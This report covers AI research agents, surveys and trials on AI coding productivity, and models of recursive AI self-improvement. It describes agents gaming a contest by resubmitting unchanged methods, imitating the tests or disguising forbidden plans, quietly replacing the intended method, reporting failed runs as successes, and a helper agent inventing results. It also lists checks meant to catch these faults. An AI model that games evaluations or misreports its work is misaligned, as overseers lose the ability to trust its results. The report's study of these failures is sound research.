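The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, debugged GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. In a survey before the test, nine of eleven respondents had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

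The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the tabular model, found none that worked and concluded that none could. One author called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

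More money would probably not have helped, since both agents used less than half of their budget for model use. AI reviewers had also warned them about many of the faults that the authors later found in their work. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to design better experiments or start again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. This agent did find a dataset with a real rather than artificial shift, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in mostly the same ways. That makes it less likely that the first agent software caused the failures.

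Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at open-ended research. The team also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred its own approach to the question. The team discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. It published the reviews so that others can check the grading. Anthropic had restricted the AI research abilities of its strongest model, Fable 5, so the team could not test it.

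### How often people step in

Most everyday research is more open-ended than improving a fixed score but better defined than exploring an open question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgment on its own measurements.

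Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60 per cent of such tasks, for instance, they would have completed fewer than 30 per cent unaided. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true rates could differ.

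By mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, though this doesn't measure how much they achieved. Researchers used them mainly for code, and increasingly for technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. Fortune (2026) contrasts the intern with OpenAI's goal for March 2028, a system that could set its own research questions.

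### Carrying out an idea and choosing one

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people do all the experiments, so that they could compare ideas separately from the skill of whoever carried them out. They randomly assigned one idea about language processing to each of 43 researchers. Of these ideas, 19 came from human experts and 24 from an AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours turning their idea into a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the results from 1 to 10, and the table compares these scores with earlier scores for the ideas alone.

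| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Expert reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas before testing, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more after testing. They ended up lower than the human ideas' scores, although with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and newer models may choose better ideas. Even expert reviewers could not reliably tell beforehand which ideas would work, which is a problem for anyone who uses agents to generate them.

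Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of choice, the next step in a research session. It asked models to suggest one at 129 moments in real sessions when the researcher was about to take an unproductive detour. A judge, also a Claude model, saw how each session ended and compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were weak.

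Agents need less judgment when trials are quick. Suppose only 2 per cent of an agent's ideas are good. After 150 trials of 30 minutes, it has a 95 per cent chance of having tried at least one good idea, which the team can identify if the score is reliable. If each trial takes two weeks and the team can run only three, the chance is 6 per cent. In the contest on unwanted behaviour, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose the idea in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores, which may be because the trials were quick.

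*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that implements ideas from language models, runs them in parallel and uses the results to choose what to try next. Within ten rounds, the search cut the time to pretrain a small model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. On a task that trains a model further after pretraining, it raised the score from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent. When the team instead trained the idea-generating model to produce high-scoring ideas, its average idea improved but its best did not, because it settled on simple ideas.

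The agents in the behaviour contest also converged on a few kinds of method. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach close to one in the existing literature. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. The agents therefore increased the rate of experiments much more than the range of experiments.

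People can push agents to find more novel methods. Chen and colleagues ran two more searches in which an AI judge rejected methods that were not new enough. The judge's novelty score for the winning sycophancy method rose from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. The new methods did at least as well as the earlier ones on the tests the agents were optimising for. In a separate behavioural audit, the new power-seeking method did much better, but the new sycophancy method did worse.

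Agents are weak at choosing ideas, but it is unclear how much this limits progress. Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly through small steps, in which people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that agents are good at this work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems could become better at optimising research benchmarks without improving at broader tasks. If people still have to make the important choices, their time may become the bottleneck.

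### Wrong results from working code

An agent can also make research less productive, because code that runs without errors may not test the intended idea. Trehan and Chopra tried to produce four machine learning papers with AI systems, and three attempts failed. One of the failed attempts was meant to combine a model that predicts its environment with a method that searches through possible actions. Training hit a time limit after 1 per cent of its steps, and the agent rewrote the program to use a simpler, standard method. Anyone who saw only the final score would have wrongly attributed it to the original idea.

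The systems also tested a hypothesis even though their baseline scored 95 per cent below its published level. Even a poor new method could easily beat such a baseline. The systems sometimes reported success after experiments that had clearly failed. These problems did not ruin every attempt, since the fourth paper was accepted at a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The tests used models from 2025, and later agents are better engineers, but the agents in the NeurIPS test still chose poor data.

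Agents can also raise a score without improving the method. Among the 1,601 methods in the behaviour contest, Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. One resubmission reached the top three, but no other kind of cheating did.

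A third risk is that nobody checks the results. Checking all 1,601 methods at an hour each would take one person 200 working days. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. When several agents work together, one can also build on another's false report. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented results, although the main agent caught all five.

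### What automatic checks can catch

Software can do part of this checking. The table lists checks that Chen and colleagues used. It also includes reading the raw logs, which Trehan and Chopra recommend, and repeating runs with new random seeds.

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Score the model on a test hidden from the agent | The method works only on the tests the agent optimised |
| Test general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following | The method damages other abilities |
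| Compare the code with the written method before training | The code does something else or uses forbidden data |
| Save the written method before the results arrive | The agent changes its explanation to fit the results |
| Repeat the winning run with new seeds | The score was lucky |
| Read the raw logs instead of the agent's summary | The agent reports a failed run as a success |

The second check, for example, would reject a model that learned to admit uncertainty by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would miss damage to an ability that nobody tested. The third check relies on another AI model, which may overlook the same mistakes as the agent. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of cheating may not hold for agents that try harder.

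None of these checks can show whether a question is interesting or whether the evidence supports a broad conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research of this kind can contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving people confident in a false result. AI reviewers might catch some of these errors, since they found many of the faults in the two rejected NeurIPS papers. But they may criticise everything, and researchers would have to give the same reviewers good papers to find out.

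## Measured effects of AI coding tools on researchers' output and range

Economists and software engineers have measured how much people get done with AI tools, because tests of what agents can do alone don't show how much agents help their users. Most of these studies cover professional programmers, not machine learning researchers, so they apply most directly to the coding part of an experiment.

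The studies are hard to compare. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, while a typical study used about five. Benefits appeared more often in people's own impressions than in measurements of output or statistical tests.

### Time per task

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. Those tools are now out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

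METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

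An 18 per cent cut in time would let a developer complete 22 per cent more tasks. But both later intervals include zero, though METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

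If developers hold back a few such tasks, a trial can miss a large gain. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 3 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 64 hours without AI and 28 with it, a saving of 56 per cent. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

If nobody would have done the 20-hour tasks without AI, then AI made them feasible rather than saving 18 hours of work on each. A trial that compares times on a fixed list of tasks can't measure this effect.

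Counting completed tasks avoids part of this problem. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026) cites three randomised field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more. This is compatible with the early METR trial, whose participants were experts working on code they knew well.

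Better coding models may not bring matching gains in output. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) concludes that developers did not get more work done with models that scored higher. It notes that earlier field experiments compared working with AI to working without it, so they can't show what a better model adds.

### Speed and value in people's own estimates

Surveys are the main source of estimates for 2026 tools. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, more than half of them researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

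AI tools can increase the speed of work more than its value because they change which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher runs four 10-hour experiments in a 40-hour week. With AI, each takes 8 hours, and the researcher spends the 8 hours saved building a dashboard that would take 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report a threefold gain in speed. But if the dashboard is worth half an experiment, the value of the week's work has risen by only 12.5 per cent, and the number of experiments hasn't changed.

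The estimates of value are uncertain. One question asked how many months respondents would have needed to do equally valuable work without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. METR designed the questions so that one answer would be roughly the reciprocal of the other, but the answers implied noticeably different gains. On one version of the question, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's trial found that AI slowed people down in the same period as the recalled gain, though the trial measured time on a particular kind of work.

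METR has reasons to suspect that respondents exaggerated their gains. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer a long survey about AI. But respondents who use AI mainly for routine code may have overlooked some benefits, such as attempting a harder project.

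Researchers can also estimate time savings from records of what people did. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in seven staff members' Claude Code sessions. This avoids asking people to judge their own speed, but it probably overstates the gain. The records leave out tasks that people did without AI, and staff often specialise in their tasks, so they would have needed less time without AI than the model estimated. METR had also checked the model's estimates against only 34 known times.

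### Merged code

Companies and open-source projects can count finished changes instead. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others review before it is merged into the shared code. Anthropic (2025) reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67 per cent when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. The figure comes from records rather than memory, but Anthropic had no comparison group, so other changes at the company could explain part of the rise.

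vLLM and SGLang are open-source machine learning tools that run trained language models efficiently. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) examined all 33,228 pull requests merged into the two projects up to June 2026.

| Average per month | vLLM, Feb–Sep 2023 | vLLM, Jan 2025–Jun 2026 | SGLang, Jan–May 2024 | SGLang, Jan 2025–Jun 2026 |
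|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
| Authors | at most 38 | 274 | at most 42 | 186 |
| Requests per author | at least 1 | 2.9 | at least 1 | 4.0 |
| Comments per request | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.74 | 2.81 |

Li and colleagues' monthly count included only authors who had merged at least one request, so the early periods can't have had more authors than merged requests. In vLLM, merged requests grew 21-fold and the number of authors grew at least sevenfold. Output per author therefore rose at most 2.9-fold in vLLM and 4-fold in SGLang, and probably by less, since some early authors must have merged more than one request.

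Even that rise may have little to do with AI coding tools. Language models became far more popular over these years, which gave people more reasons to work on software that runs them, and companies may have paid more of them to do it full-time. Li and colleagues had no similar project without AI tools for comparison. The typical request stayed at around 20 added lines, so people don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

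Accounts labelled as bots submitted fewer than 0.2 per cent of the requests. But GitHub lists the person who submits a change as its author even if a coding agent wrote it, so the records can't show how much of the code AI wrote. The figure therefore doesn't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that people drove almost all the growth.

About 40 per cent of the authors in a typical month since 2025 were new to the project. Many people evidently contributed to specialised software for the first time, as one would expect if agents helped them with unfamiliar code. But popular projects attract newcomers anyway, and a small fix doesn't show that a newcomer could run a previously infeasible experiment.

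### Where the extra code goes

A September 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent.

Amdahl's law gives one possible explanation. If writing code took 36 per cent of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, the whole would become

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3 times as fast.

This is only a rough illustration, because more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. The extra activity may come from saving changes more often, starting projects that are never released or rewriting code that an agent got wrong, all of which add little or nothing to the finished software.

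Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Eighty-two per cent felt they spent less time writing code, while work shifted modestly towards checking it. The researchers call directing, judging and correcting AI output "supervisory engineering work", and suggest that it takes up some of the time saved. The engineers reported impressions rather than hours, so the study can't show how much.

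Discussion of each change has also increased. vLLM had 38 pull requests a month with an average of 0.87 comments each, or about 33 comments in total. By 2025 and 2026, it had 797 a month with 3.63 comments each, or almost 2,900 in total, an 87-fold increase. Automated comments account for an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the rise in comments per request. The rise may also reflect more careful review or more newcomers who need help. Either way, experienced members of the project have much more to read.

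In research, running and interpreting the experiment also take time. Alimena expects validation and scientific judgment to become the limiting resources if the ability to write code grows faster than the ability to review it. A 180 per cent increase in code could then increase findings even less than it increases releases. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for machine learning research.

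### Work that nobody would have done otherwise

In Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own staff, survey respondents estimated that, on average, 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This is the best-known figure on whether AI leads people to do different work rather than just more of it. The study combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and records of Claude Code use.

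In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents estimated the percentage of their current work with Claude that "wouldn't have happened otherwise", which the question explained as work that no one would have done if Claude hadn't. This is stricter than asking people what they would not have done themselves, because it excludes work that a colleague would have taken over. But it requires respondents to guess what colleagues would have done. The question also sets no time limit, so respondents may differ on whether to count an experiment that would have happened a year later.

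The possible answers were 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and 80–100 per cent. Calculating an average requires a number for each band, most naturally the midpoint. A respondent who thinks Claude led to no additional work has to choose 0–20 per cent and then counts as 10 per cent, so the average would be 10 per cent even if every respondent thought this. With midpoints, an average of 27 per cent is compatible with true averages from 17 to 37 per cent. If half the respondents chose the lowest band and meant zero, the average would fall to 22 per cent.

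The percentage also covers only work done with Claude. Respondents used Claude in 59 per cent of their work on average, so the additional work made up roughly 16 per cent of everything they did. (The exact share could differ, because heavy users may have given higher or lower answers than light users.)

Much of the 27 per cent was work other than experiments. Engineers mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and small repairs to badly organised code, as well as exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. In the usage records, 8.6 per cent of Claude Code tasks were such minor repairs and conveniences. Making a dashboard feasible doesn't necessarily widen the range of ideas that researchers test. Anthropic didn't ask respondents how much of the additional work fell into each category, but if a third of it was exploratory, that third made up about 5 per cent of all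 their work.

Some details suggest that Claude Code broadened research at Anthropic. Building new features made up 54.6 per cent of the pre-training team's use of the tool, and Anthropic says that much of this was running extra experiments. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each exploring a different approach to a problem. Engineers also worked outside their specialities. For example, one who normally wrote server software built a complex user interface. But extra experiments may be close variants of earlier ones. The records also give only shares of use, so they don't show how many more experiments the team ran.

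The way Anthropic recruited respondents may also have raised the figure. About half answered posts in internal chat channels, and the rest answered direct messages, which had a 31 per cent response rate. The survey asked for their names, and respondents were judging their employer's product. They also had unusually early access to AI tools, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

No independent group seems to have repeated the question, and METR's evidence is the nearest substitute. Developers in its second trial said they attempted different tasks when they had agents. The gap between threefold speed and at most twofold value in its survey is what one would expect if people used AI partly for less valuable tasks. Both findings support the idea that AI changes what people do, and suggest that much of the additional work is worth less than the work they already did.

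Researchers often assume a larger effect on exploration. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that agents cut literature reviews, data processing and the rebuilding of baselines from weeks to days, so that people can pursue more ideas and drop bad ones sooner. As evidence it cites two studies of other work, including one in which people finished a programming exercise 55.8 per cent faster with GitHub Copilot, and it acknowledges that neither measures research with agents. Alimena suggests, more cautiously, that easier coding could make speculative ideas practical to test without shortening projects. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of the effect on exploration.

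### Knowing less about more code

Extra experiments are useful only if researchers can interpret them, which often requires knowing how the code works. In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested how AI affects this knowledge. Each of 69 students, researchers and professional developers did two programming tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, with up to 75 minutes for each. A language model then wrote questions about their code, such as why they had chosen a certain approach. The team discarded trivial or unclear questions and graded the participants' answers by hand.

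In a study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, the median participant completed 84 per cent of a task with AI and 35 per cent without. The median share of correct answers was lower with AI, at 87.5 per cent compared with 100 per cent without. After adjusting for the task, the person's experience and other factors, the team estimates that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (range 1 to 11). AI users also seemed to finish sooner, but this difference disappeared when the team looked only at each person's first task.

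The drop was much larger on one task, where master's students wrote tests for a program. With AI, their average completeness rose from 46 to 90 per cent, but their average share of correct answers fell from 93 to 55 per cent. Only about a dozen students did this task, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, people seem to have learned least about the code where AI did most of the work.

AI users also had more code to explain. Multiplying the median completeness by the median share of correct answers gives a crude estimate that they understood enough code for about 74 per cent of a task, compared with 35 per cent without AI. But they also had code that they could not explain, and a single wrong line in it can invalidate an experiment's result.

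Other trials also found that AI help can reduce understanding. Anthropic tested engineers who were learning Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants, mostly junior, averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz if they had used AI and 67 per cent if they had not. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that an agent that edited participants' code directly raised productivity but harmed understanding, compared with a chat assistant that gave only high-level help.

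Using AI may not make the code worse. Borg (2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, almost all of them professionals, in which some added a feature to a web application with AI and some without. Other developers then extended the code without AI, and there was no significant difference between the two groups' code in how easy it was to extend. Taken with the quiz results, this suggests that AI mainly weakens the author's knowledge of the code rather than its quality. A researcher can compensate by reading the code before trusting a surprising result, but this uses up some of the time the agent saved.

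### More automated research without twice the progress

The people who train AI models might see the largest gains, since they have the best tools and study how to use them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. It also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

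The two findings are compatible. If the work Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff could complete 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as much work. To double their output, they would also have to do the other 74 per cent about 1.5 times as fast. That is possible, since Claude helps with much of that work too, but the index alone doesn't show it. If supervising Claude's share took a quarter of the time that work used to take, the multiple would fall from 1.35 to 1.24.

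Doubling the amount of work does not necessarily double progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of computing power for experiments can limit the gain, and improvements may get harder to find. Successful experiments also take time to affect a finished model, so research from August may not have influenced any model that Anthropic could measure in September.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish figures that would help distinguish between these explanations, including how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The share of advances would be more informative than the share of work that Claude leads, because an agent could lead a quarter of the tasks without producing a quarter of the advances.

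### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study of range would assign access to AI tools at random, record every experiment and measure how much each one differs from earlier work. It would also have to avoid the difficulties METR had. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* also proposes a controlled evaluation.

Many people now refuse to work without AI, so a study should not take it away. All research groups could keep their usual tools, while half, chosen at random, receive a large allowance for running coding agents over six months. Assigning the allowance to whole groups would stop people from sharing it with colleagues who were not assigned one. Researchers would also have no incentive to hold back particular tasks, because each group would have the same tools for all its work.

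Half the groups in each set should also receive extra GPU time. If agents help only the groups with extra GPU time, computing power was limiting the others. If agents help both kinds of group equally, coding or interpretation was probably the main limit.

Most importantly, before anyone received the allowance, every group would list the ideas it would like to test, the most working days it would spend on each, and the number of days it expected each to take. If a group then tested an idea it had rejected as too much work, that experiment would be evidence of a wider range. Some groups without the allowance would also test ideas they had rejected, because people misjudge how much work an experiment will take. Comparing the groups with and without the allowance would correct for this.

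| What to record | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Every run, including failures | Number of experiments |
| Working hours, agent use and GPU time | Cost of each experiment |
| Ideas rejected beforehand as too much work | Newly feasible experiments |
| Distance from the group's own and other published work | Reach |
| Independent repeats of a random sample | Share of findings that are correct |
| Questions to researchers about their own code | Understanding |

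Experts who don't know which groups had the allowance could rate the distance. Ideally they would read short descriptions in a standard form, because an agent's writing style might otherwise make a familiar idea look new or reveal which groups had used an agent. Software could also check whether an experiment combines methods that no earlier paper combined. The team should also compare the groups with each other, in case agents lead them all towards the same ideas.

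Suppose each group normally runs ten experiments in six months that experts rate as far from earlier work, with a standard deviation of five between groups. About 44 groups with the allowance and 44 without would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase to 13. Detecting an increase to 11 with the same probability would take about 390 of each. A company with several hundred researchers could start more cheaply by giving its next agent to randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest, provided it already records its experiments.

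## Whether better tools speed up the making of better tools

Researchers also use their tools to build new tools, so a modest gain today could lead to larger gains later. Whether it does depends on how much each tool speeds up work on the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to build.

### Gains that stop, accumulate or feed back

A kernel that cuts the time of every training run by 20 per cent gives researchers a one-off gain. They keep the benefit, but they don't get any faster until somebody finds another improvement.

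Gains accumulate as researchers add improvements. Ten kernels that each cut the remaining time by 20 per cent leave about 11 per cent of the original. But if each kernel still takes the team a year to write, the team is making improvements no faster than before.

A better tool feeds back into toolmaking when it shortens the work on the next one. Suppose a team needs 12 months to build its first tool, and each tool cuts the time needed for the next by 10 per cent. The team then builds ten tools in 78 months instead of 120. But people tend to make the easiest improvements first. If each tool takes a ninth more work than the one before, the two effects cancel and every tool takes 12 months. If the work grows faster than that, new tools arrive more and more slowly, even though each one helps to build the next.

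### From frameworks to models and back

Frameworks and fast kernels made it practical to train large language models, which now write code, including code for kernels and frameworks. Better kernels make the next models cheaper to train, and those models may write better code. The table gives figures for each step where available.

| Link | Figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and kernels make large models practical | FlashAttention brought speed-ups of 2 to 4 times | How much later large models would have appeared without it |
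| Models write code | Engineers at Anthropic merged about 8 times as many lines per day in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Whether the extra lines were useful |
| The code improves kernels | An agent-written kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as an expert baseline | Whether other operations would gain as much |
| Better kernels speed up the next model | None from the kernel projects described earlier | The size of the effect |

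The FlashAttention figure comes from *AutoKernel* (2026), a paper on agents that write kernels. Cunningham and colleagues cite the merged-lines figure. The kernel in the third row is the contest entry by Luo and colleagues.

Models that write kernels are the best-measured example of tools helping to make better tools. The best models of early 2025 succeeded on fewer than 20 per cent of KernelBench tasks. According to *AutoKernel*, a 2026 system called CUDA Agent produced faster code than PyTorch's own compiler on every task with a single operation or a short sequence of operations, and on 92 per cent of tasks with a complete architecture.

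Tools can also make agents more useful. Earlier versions of FlashAttention used CUDA C++, but its developers wrote FlashAttention-4 in a Python-based language that compiles when the program runs. Schambach and colleagues say this makes the code well suited to agents. They also gave their eight agents a benchmark program that recorded every result and a description of the change in a shared file, so each agent could see what the others had tried. They did not run the same agents on an older version of FlashAttention, so nobody knows how much the new language helped.

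None of these studies tracks the whole loop, from a better kernel to a better model to a still better kernel. Multiplying the figures in the table would not give the loop's overall strength, because one is a count of lines of code and others are comparisons of running times. Economists therefore estimate that strength with a mathematical model.

### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones, who later wrote *Recipes and Economic Growth*, published a model of discovery in 1995 that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. New discoveries depend on research effort and on the existing stock of ideas:

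discoveries per year = L^λ × A^φ,

where L is research effort and A is the stock of ideas. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. For AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the training computation, A doubles.

Old ideas can help people find new ones, which raises φ. Researchers can also use up the easy ideas, which lowers it. The table shows what happens when the stock of ideas doubles while research effort stays the same.

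| φ | Discoveries per year | Growth rate of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | falls by 29% |
| 1 | twice as many | stays the same |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | rises by 41% |

Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs, such as staff and chips, only if φ is above 1. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also put φ below 1.

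AI adds a second path. More efficient training produces more capable models, and these models contribute to research. With this path included, the condition becomes

φ + λ × e × c > 1,

where e is the response of research effort to AI capability and c is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The paths add up, so AI can push the total above 1 even if φ alone is too low.

Frameworks, kernels and experiment software plausibly act mainly through the stock of ideas. They embody earlier discoveries and make later ones easier to test, so φ would already include their effect. Coding agents plausibly act mainly through AI capability, because a more capable model makes a better agent. Cunningham and colleagues do not divide tools this way, and the division isn't strict, since a kernel that an agent writes becomes part of the stock. On this reading, decades of better frameworks and libraries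 did not produce self-sustaining acceleration on their own, and the open question is how much agents add.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as

λ / (1 − φ) × e × c > 1.

The first factor is the return to research. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One estimate is that efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so the return is about 1.

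The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining the results of many tests. One point on the index is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Across models, a 1 per cent increase in training computation goes with a rise of about 0.065 points. If better algorithms help as much as extra computation does, c is about 6.5, and tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points.

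The product therefore exceeds 1 if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. At that threshold, a 15 per cent rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds one point of capability. That point raises research effort by another 15 per cent, which is enough to add the next point.

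The estimated gain is smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Estimates of uplift at that time were not clearly above zero. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The strength of the loop is then

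1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

### What a loop below 1 still does

A loop of 0.59 still amplifies progress. Suppose extra staff and chips raise research effort by 1 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 1 per cent, which makes models more capable, and their help raises research effort by a further 0.59 per cent. That leads to another 0.35 per cent, then 0.20 per cent, and so on. The total is

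1 + 0.59 + 0.35 + 0.20 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate this multiple, which follows from their numbers only if the elasticities stay constant. (Using natural logarithms throughout gives 0.56 and 2.3.) The same multiple applies to long-run growth, so with the same growth in staff and chips, efficiency would grow about 2.4 times as fast as it would without help from AI.

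If outside research effort tripled every year, a multiple of 2.4 would eventually raise the annual gain in efficiency from threefold to 14-fold. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold. The loop may therefore be weaker than 0.59, or its effects may take years to appear fully. The second explanation is plausible because coding agents have been in wide use only since 2025.

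### How far the estimate depends on its inputs

The fourfold uplift is the weakest input. It is self-reported, and earlier trials and surveys found that people tend to overestimate such gains. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also comes from a survey that Anthropic published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may not be valid to combine the fourfold gain with the 16 points.

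The table changes one input at a time. These are illustrative calculations, not results from the paper.

| Assumption | Loop | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Values from Cunningham and colleagues | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Twofold uplift, the top of METR's range for value | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 1.4-fold uplift, the bottom of that range | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Fourfold uplift, but only for staff, who make up a third of spending | 0.19 | 1.2 |
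| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.23 | no limit |
| Fourfold uplift, all of it from the last 8 points | 1.23 | no limit |

The row on staff matters because research uses computing power as well as staff time. An older estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If, in line with that share, each 1% increase in staff time raises total effort by about a third of 1%, making staff 4 times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold.

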